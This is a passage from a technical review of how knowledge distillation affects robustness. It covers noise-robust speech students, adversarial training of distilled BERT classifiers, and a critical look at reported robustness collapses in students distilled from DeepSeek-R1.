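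The correlation student was much less accurate than the standard student at identifying singers from clean recordings (54.04% compared with 68.04%). Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues attribute this to the pitch shifts and frequency filters in the noisy training data, which they say teach the student to ignore pitch and timbre. Their explanation is plausible, since shifting the pitch of a recording can change whose voice it sounds like without changing the words, but confirming it would require training a student without those two distortions. Someone distilling a model for several tasks should leave out any distortion that changes a feature one of them depends on.

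### Self-distillation without compression

Two methods from 2026 use a copy of the model as the teacher, so they show what clean targets can add when the student is the same size as the teacher.

Baik, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, start from a trained recognizer with about 110 million parameters and insert a short stage before its usual fine-tuning:

1. Make a copy of the model's encoder, the part that turns sound into features, to serve as the teacher.
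2. Give the teacher a clean recording and the student a noisy version of it.
3. Compare each network's features with 512 typical feature vectors, or prototypes, and turn the similarities into probabilities.
4. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities at three different layers.
5. After each update, move the teacher's weights 0.1% of the way towards the student's.

This stage needs no transcripts and takes half an hour, compared with about 12 hours for fine-tuning. The table gives WERs in percent. "Babble" is the sound of many people talking.

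| SNR of training noise | Method | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | White noise, 10 dB | Babble, 0 dB | Babble, 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 15.49 | 3.55 | 19.11 | 2.92 |
| 0 to 15 dB | Fine-tuning | 2.07 | 10.89 | 3.18 | 13.78 | 2.78 |
| 0 to 15 dB | DASH | 1.96 | 10.27 | 3.00 | 13.11 | 2.64 |
| −5 to 10 dB | Fine-tuning | 2.14 | 10.34 | 3.14 | 13.06 | 2.71 |
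| −5 to 10 dB | DASH | 2.02 | 10.34 | 3.05 | 12.78 | 2.68 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on noise again provides most of the robustness. DASH lowers WER by about another 5% relative when the training noise is quieter. Its advantage shrinks with the louder training noise and disappears for white noise at 0 dB. At 0 dB, fine-tuning alone on the louder noise does about as well as DASH on the quieter noise. DASH's clearer benefit is on clean speech, where it avoids the small drop in accuracy that noisy fine-tuning causes.

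DASH also trains on about 3,230 hours of additional speech, which could explain part of its lead. But the extra speech isn't enough by itself. A version with a fixed teacher and only one matched layer had WERs of 2.10% on the clean test recordings and 4.45% on the more difficult ones, about the same as fine-tuning alone (2.14% and 4.40%).

*EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to large audio language models, which answer written questions about a recording. The student receives noisy audio and writes several answers. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the clean audio and gives its probabilities for each next word of those answers, and the student learns to match them. The student also earns a reward for correct answers, with a bonus if its probabilities agree with the teacher's. Wrong answers get no bonus, even when the probabilities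 agree.

For the model Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy at −10 dB rose from 59.33% to 62.94% on 3,600 questions, while fine-tuning on noisy audio reached only 60.31%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 76.56% to 77.56%. But the benefit depends heavily on the noise level, as a test on 1,200 of the questions shows:

| SNR | −10 dB | −5 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, points | +6.00 | +2.08 | +1.17 | +0.08 | −1.25 |

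The gain disappears by 5 dB. The loss at 10 dB is 15 questions and may be due to chance, given the improvement on clean audio. Across 15 other distortions, including echo, clipping and compression, average accuracy fell by 0.47 points. Two other audio models gained only 0.21 and 0.85 points at −10 dB. EchoDistill is therefore useful mainly when the noise is louder than the signal, and perhaps only for some models.

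Neither method provides much evidence about compression. A student that starts as a copy of its teacher already handles clean audio well and only has to learn to handle noise, whereas a small student has to learn both at once. Huang and colleagues' one-layer student lost accuracy on clean speech, which is a reason to doubt that these methods could improve noise robustness in a much smaller student without a similar loss.

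### Distil-Whisper keeps the teacher's encoder

A student can also stay fairly robust without added noise in training if it keeps the part of the teacher that processes the sound. In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) used Whisper large-v2 as the teacher, a speech recognizer with 1.55 billion parameters trained on 680,000 hours of speech from the web. Its encoder turns sound into features, and its decoder writes the text. They copied all 32 encoder layers into the student and froze them, but kept only two of the 32 decoder layers. They then trained the decoder on Whisper's transcripts and word probabilities for about 21,000 hours of varied speech. The student has 756 million parameters and runs 5.8 times as fast as the teacher.

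Gandhi and colleagues then added white noise or the sound of a busy pub to clean test recordings. As the noise grew louder, the student's WER rose less steeply than that of models trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and came close to Whisper's. They attribute this to the shared encoder. On CHiME-4, a test set of noisy speech, the student's WER was 14.0% against Whisper's 11.8%. The gap was almost as large on FLEURS, a set of read Wikipedia sentences (6.3% against 4.2%), so noise may not be the cause.

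Shrinking the encoder did more damage than shrinking the decoder. In shorter training runs, halving the encoder to 16 layers raised average WER on unfamiliar datasets from 7.4% to 10.5%. Reducing the decoder from 32 layers to two had raised it by only 2.1 points, although that removed more parameters. Gandhi and colleagues did not test the smaller encoder under added noise, so its noise robustness is unknown. Keeping the full encoder frozen also limits compression, since the student can't be much smaller than half of Whisper's size. A student as small as DistilHuBERT can't copy the whole encoder, and adding noise during training is the better-tested way to make it robust.

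## Does robust retraining help distilled language models?

Retraining on altered text makes small distilled classifiers harder to fool, but it lowers their accuracy on unaltered text far more than their teacher's. The direct evidence dates from 2021 and concerns students of BERT, an early language model fine-tuned for tasks such as sorting film reviews. The evidence for small models that generate text is indirect. A comparison from August 2026 links one kind of distillation to a collapse in robustness, but it involves no retraining.

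### How altered text differs from a noisy image

Changing a pixel value by 1/255 doesn't stop a picture from showing a cat, but text can't be changed in such small steps. A language model converts each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A wrong letter in "terrible" can split the word into several unfamiliar tokens, so the model receives quite different vectors even though a human reader hardly notices. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" is also a small edit, but it reverses the meaning, so limiting the number of changed letters or words doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same.

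Researchers approximate small perturbations of text in several ways:

- Random typos and stray spaces imitate ordinary noise and don't depend on the model.
- Synonym swaps replace the words that matter most to a particular model.
- Back-translation turns a sentence into another language and back, which usually gives a paraphrase.
- Embedding perturbations apply PGD to the vectors. This is fast because the vectors have gradients, but the result usually corresponds to no actual text.

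TextFooler, a common synonym attack, works as follows.

1. Remove each word in turn and record how much the classifier's score changes.
2. Take the most influential word and look up words with similar embeddings.
3. Substitute one that keeps the sentence close enough to the original by a similarity score.
4. Continue with the next most influential word until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of m words, each with n possible replacements, has (n + 1)ᵐ versions. For 20 words with 10 replacements each, that is about 7 × 10²⁰. TextFooler can't try them all, so accuracy under it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as accuracy under PGD is for images. But the measured accuracy can also be too low, because some swaps change the meaning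 and the classifier's "wrong" answer may then be right.

### Retraining BERT's students

In *RoSearch*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) attacked distilled students with TextFooler before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The teacher was a BERT with 110 million parameters. One student, PKD, had 67 million parameters and also learned from BERT's inner layers. The other, AdaBERT, had 6.4 million parameters and an architecture found by automatic search. The students first learned from BERT on clean text. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned them with adversarial examples and the true labels, without the teacher.

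The SST-2 task is to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the AG News task is to sort news items into four topics. For BERT, "before" means with ordinary fine-tuning and "after" means with adversarial fine-tuning.

| Data and model | Clean, before | Clean, after | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 92.3 | 92.1 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 2% |
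| SST-2, PKD | 90.7 | 83.7 | 6.2 | 14.0 | 47% |
| SST-2, AdaBERT | 89.0 | 73.4 | 7.1 | 22.0 | 51% |
| AG News, BERT | 95.0 | 94.0 | 27.0 | 35.8 | 10% |
| AG News, PKD | 94.8 | 90.0 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 89% |

The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of inputs that would have to be attacked for retraining to raise overall accuracy, assuming all errors are equally serious.

Clean distillation left both students, AdaBERT and PKD, less robust than BERT, which was itself not robust. On SST-2, the attack had to change about 19% of the words to fool BERT, but only 14% or 15% to fool the students. Retraining tripled AdaBERT's accuracy under attack to 22.0%, slightly above that of the adversarially trained BERT, but lowered its accuracy on clean sentences by 15.6 points, two fifths of its lead over random guessing. On AG News, retraining raised PKD's accuracy under attack by only 0.6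 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 4.8 points.

BERT lost much less accuracy, which suggests, as did some of the image results, that small models lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust. Size may not be the whole reason, though, because the three networks have different architectures and the students no longer had their teacher's guidance during the second stage. ARD, which keeps that guidance, often did better with image students than adversarial training alone. Guo and colleagues didn't try it on text because they considered the teacher too fragile to contribute to robustness. The image results cast doubt on that reason, since even a teacher with no robustness gave useful labels for clean inputs.

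They did test whether a student inherits robustness from an adversarially trained BERT. On SST-2, the results for AdaBERT were:

| Training text | Ordinary BERT as teacher, clean | Ordinary BERT, TextFooler | Adversarially trained BERT, clean | Adversarially trained BERT, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 89.0 | 7.1 | 87.5 | 7.3 |
| With adversarial examples added | 87.3 | 7.6 | 86.5 | 7.9 |

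The robust teacher made almost no difference. Its own accuracy under attack was only 21.3%, so the students had little robustness to inherit. The added examples also helped little, probably because they came from attacks on BERT. AdaBERT misclassified 46% of the texts that fool BERT, and PKD misclassified 44%. But a student also has weaknesses of its own, and fixed examples aimed at another network don't expose them, as Goldblum and colleagues' image results also suggested.

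### A different architecture instead of retraining

Guo and colleagues' own remedy was to look for a more robust student architecture. Their program distills BERT into candidate networks, measures each one's size, clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler attacks, and makes small changes to the best ones to produce new candidates. None of the candidates receives adversarial training.

The student found for SST-2 has 24 million parameters and was 84.1% accurate on clean sentences and 45.8% under attack. The retrained PKD had almost the same clean accuracy, but only 14.0% under attack. On AG News, a student with 16.9 million parameters reached 90.3% on clean text and 47.8% under attack. If these figures hold up, architecture matters more than adversarial fine-tuning, and a small text model can still have some robustness. The more robust candidates tended to have a moderate number of self-attention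 layers, which relate every word to every other, and a moderate number of connections between layers.

But the search selected students for their resistance to TextFooler, which is also the only attack in the final comparison. TextFooler chooses which words to replace by measuring how the classifier's score changes when a word is removed. An architecture whose scores hardly change could therefore resist the attack without being robust, much as a model with masked gradients can resist PGD. Ruling this out would require a test with a different attack. The search also takes a lot of computation (about sixteen V100 graphics cards), since every candidate has to be distilled and attacked. The advantage of the new students also depends partly on how much size matters. The scoring rule subtracts two points for every million parameters, and under that rule the original AdaBERT scores 83.3 and the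 new SST-2 student 81.9.

### MATE-KD looks for text on which teacher and student disagree

The attacks so far rely on the assumption that editing the text doesn't change its correct label. *MATE-KD* (Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh, 2021) avoids this assumption by using the teacher to label the altered text. It adds a third network, the generator, which is a language model trained to fill in missing words.

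1. Hide each token of a training sentence with a probability of 30%.
2. Let the generator fill the gaps.
3. Give the new sentence to both teacher and student, and compute the KL divergence between their outputs.
4. Train the generator to increase this divergence.
5. Train the student to reduce it, while it also learns from the original sentence with both the true label and the teacher's soft label. The three losses have equal weight.

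Each word is either chosen or not, so the choice has no useful gradient. In step 4, Rashid and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation, Gumbel-Softmax, which treats the choice as a blend of words when computing the gradient. The teacher and student still receive text made of whole words.

One of their examples changes "a surprisingly faithful remake" to "a surprisingly terrible remake". The original label no longer fits, but the teacher can label the new sentence negative. If the student is less sure than the teacher, the altered sentence gives it a stronger correction than the original would, much as attacked images do in ARD.

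The main experiment distilled RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million parameters, into a student with 82 million. The scores are averages over GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Distillation with FreeLB | 80.06 |
| Distillation | 80.77 |
| Distillation with word replacement | 81.12 |
| MATE-KD | 82.64 |
| Teacher | 85.28 |

FreeLB, which applies adversarial training to embeddings, fits badly with distillation because the teacher and student have different embeddings, so the teacher can't label a vector perturbed for the student. MATE-KD's lead is unlikely to come from tuning alone, since its gain over distillation was about the same on GLUE's separate test data (80.9 against 78.9).

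These gains are in clean accuracy, and the search for disagreement accounts for only part of them. On four of the tasks, distillation alone averaged 84.8. Adding sentences from a generator without adversarial training raised the average to 86.1, and training the generator adversarially raised it to 86.7. About two thirds of the gain on these tasks therefore came from more varied text with the teacher's labels.

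Rashid and colleagues did not test MATE-KD against attacks or typos, so whether it makes a student more robust is unknown. They did test it on two datasets of deliberately misleading sentences. On HANS, which catches models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the score rose from 58.9 to 66.6. On PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences with similar words in a different order, it rose from 36.5 to 38.3. But the lower scores are from a student trained without a teacher, so ordinary distillation could explain some or all of the improvement. The sentences in both datasets are also grammatical and clearly written, so better scores on them are little evidence that a student handles typos better.

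### Which perturbations are worth training on?

Altinisik and colleagues compared seven ways of training BERT on perturbed text. They trained it as an ordinary classifier without a teacher, so the results concern only the choice of perturbation. A2T and BERT-Attack swap words during training to increase the model's loss, and A2T-MLM is a version of A2T that takes its replacements from a language model. SSMBA, which hides words and has a language model fill them in, and back-translation both alter the text before training begins. The last two methods perturb embeddings with three steps of PGD. One trains on the true label, and the other, LDS, penalizes changes in the model's output, as TRADES does for images.

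Training time is in minutes, and all other values in the table are percentages. Attack success is the share of samples on which an attack succeeds, averaged over TextFooler and three other word-replacement attacks, so lower is better. IMDB contains long film reviews, and MR contains short ones.

| Training | Minutes, IMDB | Clean, IMDB | Attack success, IMDB | Clean, MR | Attack success, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
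| Ordinary | 79 | 93.5 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 62.0 |
| SSMBA | 113 | 93.5 | 61.0 | 85.2 | 60.3 |
| Back-translation | 211 | 93.4 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 56.5 |
| A2T | 1,601 | 92.6 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 56.1 |
| A2T-MLM | 1,494 | 92.7 | 49.2 | 83.9 | 57.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 1,495 | 92.6 | 52.6 | 84.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD on embeddings | 158 | 93.8 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 60.5 |
| LDS on embeddings | 163 | 93.2 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 61.5 |

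In Altinisik and colleagues' averages, back-translation is by far the best method on IMDB and within half a point of the best on MR. It loses almost no clean accuracy and takes about a seventh of the time. These results don't really support their conclusion that attacking the text itself during training gives the best robustness. The researchers suggest that back-translation does well on IMDB because long reviews can be paraphrased in more varied ways. If so, its advantage might be smaller for short messages or search queries.

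Swapping words during training also made the model worse on unfamiliar text. After training on MR, an ordinary BERT was 87.1% accurate on Yelp reviews, while models trained with the three word-swapping methods were between 80.4% and 83.6% accurate. A likely reason is that some swaps change a text's meaning but not its label, so the model learns from wrongly labeled examples.

Robustness to one word-swapping attack may not carry over to another. Training with A2T on IMDB lowered the success rate of the A2T attack from 59.5% to 51.1%, but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 86.5%. Training with PGD on embeddings lowered A2T's success rate further, to 43.0%, and raised TextFooler's to 94.7%. A2T uses the model's gradients to pick words and TextFooler doesn't, so gradient masking may be part of the reason. The PGD perturbations also had a length of at most 0.003, which is probably far less than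 the distance between two words, in which case the model never trained on anything like a real replacement.

Embedding perturbations are more useful for raising clean accuracy. PGD improved it by 0.3 points on IMDB and 1.3 on MR, and also helped on Yelp. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, but the difference may simply be because these perturbations are weak.

### How recent models cope with typos and altered sentences

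*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 language models. In one group of tests, the models judge the sentiment of sentences that have been altered with typos and stray spaces or rewritten in another style, such as that of Shakespeare or a tweet. On the typo-like changes, Gemini 3 Flash was 97.0% accurate, Llama-3.3-70B 93.6% and Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, 87.5%. Changes of style generally lowered accuracy more than changes to single words.

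Another group, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, contains sentences that earlier researchers had altered to mislead models. Size helps on both groups, as the scores for one family of models show:

| Model | Parameters, billions | Altered to mislead | Typos and changed style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 | 52.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 55.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 65.1 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 66.1 | 84.1 |
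| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 69.8 | 86.5 |

Most of the improvement comes below 4 billion parameters, the size range from which someone would choose a student model for a phone. However, Deniz and colleagues give no scores for the unaltered sentences, so the table can't show how much the typos reduce accuracy. The small models may just be worse at judging sentiment.

### The collapse after distillation from DeepSeek-R1

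DeepSeek-R1 is a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers also released smaller student models trained on text it wrote. Deniz and colleagues found that two of these students did extremely badly on altered sentences, although their other scores fell much less.

| Model | Altered to mislead | Typos and changed style | Secure code | Factual accuracy | Answering harmless questions |
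|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 67.2 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 79.4 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled from R1 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 60.5 | 45.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen-14B, distilled from R1 | 7.9 | 30.5 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled from R1 | 65.6 | 86.4 | 54.4 | 54.3 | 80.5 |

IDA, the method that produced the Cogito models, had much milder effects. It moderately lowered robustness to misleading sentences for Llama-3.1-8B and raised it for Qwen2.5-14B. So distillation in general doesn't cause the collapse in robustness. Deniz and colleagues attribute it to how the R1 students were trained, specifically to what they call entropy collapse.

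The explanation starts from the difference between off-policy and on-policy distillation. In off-policy distillation, the student learns to reproduce answers that the teacher has written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The student can then learn what to do after its own mistakes. This second stage requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so Deniz and colleagues argue that the R1 students had to do without it. Their loss was

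loss = −log S(y | x), averaged over prompts x and the teacher's answers y

This loss is smallest when the student gives the teacher's answer a probability of 1. According to Deniz and colleagues, this makes the student's probabilities extremely concentrated, with entropy approaching zero. The decision boundary becomes steep, and a small change to the prompt can push the student across it.

One problem with this account is that a concentrated student doesn't minimize the average loss if the teacher can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the teacher answers "positive" 70% of the time and "negative" 30%. A student that gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. The student with the lowest loss matches the teacher's probabilities, and so has the same entropy. With too little data, a student could still become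 overconfident by memorizing a single stored answer for each prompt, but the loss alone doesn't make this inevitable.

Low entropy alone also can't lower these scores. Each model in the tests always wrote its most probable next token, so concentrating the probabilities on that token doesn't change the answer, just as enlarging the logits didn't in defensive distillation. For the scores to fall, the decision boundary would have to move closer to the sentences, and the explanation includes no reason why it would.

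Deniz and colleagues never measured the students' entropy. They also list the Qwen3-8B student as distilled from R1, yet it scores about as well as R1 itself. If off-policy training were enough to destroy robustness, this model should have collapsed too, unless its training differed in some important way.

As further evidence, they gave 50 misleading sentences to each distilled model and to the model it was based on, and measured the cosine similarity between the two models' final-layer vectors just before the answer begins. A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

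| Distillation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| From DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| IDA | 0.83 | 0.53 |

R1 distillation clearly changed the models more. But the vector at this position helps determine the first token of the answer, and a model about to reason aloud will start differently from one about to write "positive". A low similarity is therefore unsurprising even if the student is perfectly robust. Measuring sensitivity to noise would require comparing the same model's vectors for the original and the altered sentence, which Deniz and colleagues didn't do.

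### Were the answers in the wrong format?

A simpler explanation is that the R1 students often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could count. The two collapsed scores come from tests that require a fixed label, such as "positive" or "negative". Four of the five misleading-sentence tasks have two possible labels and the fifth has three, so random guessing would score about 47%. The Llama student scored 2.6%. If nearly all its answers had been valid labels, it would have chosen the wrong one almost every time. Its 10.0% on typos and changed style is also far below the 50% expected from guessing. Confusion caused by altered words should push a model's scores towards chance, so it can't easily explain scores this far below chance.

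The test settings make such failures quite possible. Each model could write at most 2,048 tokens, and a student that reasons at length may reach that limit before answering. Always choosing the most probable token can also trap a model in repetition. Deniz and colleagues discuss models that ignore instructions, and their system has separate judges to detect this, but they don't report how many answers were invalid in these tests.

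The Qwen3-8B student complicates this explanation too, because it did well under the same limit. It may reason more briefly or follow instructions about the answer's format more reliably. Invalid answers are a plausible cause, but confirming this would require the models' outputs. Running the same tests on the unaltered sentences would settle much of the question. If the Llama student scored about 3% on those as well, its problem would have little to do with noise.

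A reasoning model might even be more robust. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, count backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, among the robust strategies that help with multi-step problems. A student that learns this habit from R1 might recover from a mistaken step that an ordinary model would build on. But a student could be good at recovering from its own reasoning mistakes and still be bad at reading misspelled or misleading prompts correctly.

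### The missing experiment for generative students

None of these studies retrains a small generative student on noisy prompts and compares it with an otherwise identical student trained on clean ones. Deniz and colleagues compare finished models that differ in both training data and distillation method, so their results can't show whether noisy prompts or on-policy training would have prevented the collapse.

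An experiment that separates these effects would start four students from the same model:

| | Learns from the teacher's answers | Learns from its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts | student 1 | student 2 |
| Prompts with typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences | student 3 | student 4 |

In the bottom row, the teacher would receive the clean prompt and the student the noisy one, as in Soft Randomization for images. EchoDistill trains audio models in much the same way as student 4 would be trained. Comparing the rows would show the effect of noisy prompts, and comparing the columns would show the effect of on-policy training. Each student would need tests on clean prompts, on the kinds of noise it was trained on, and on kinds it wasn't, with invalid answers counted separately from wrong ones.
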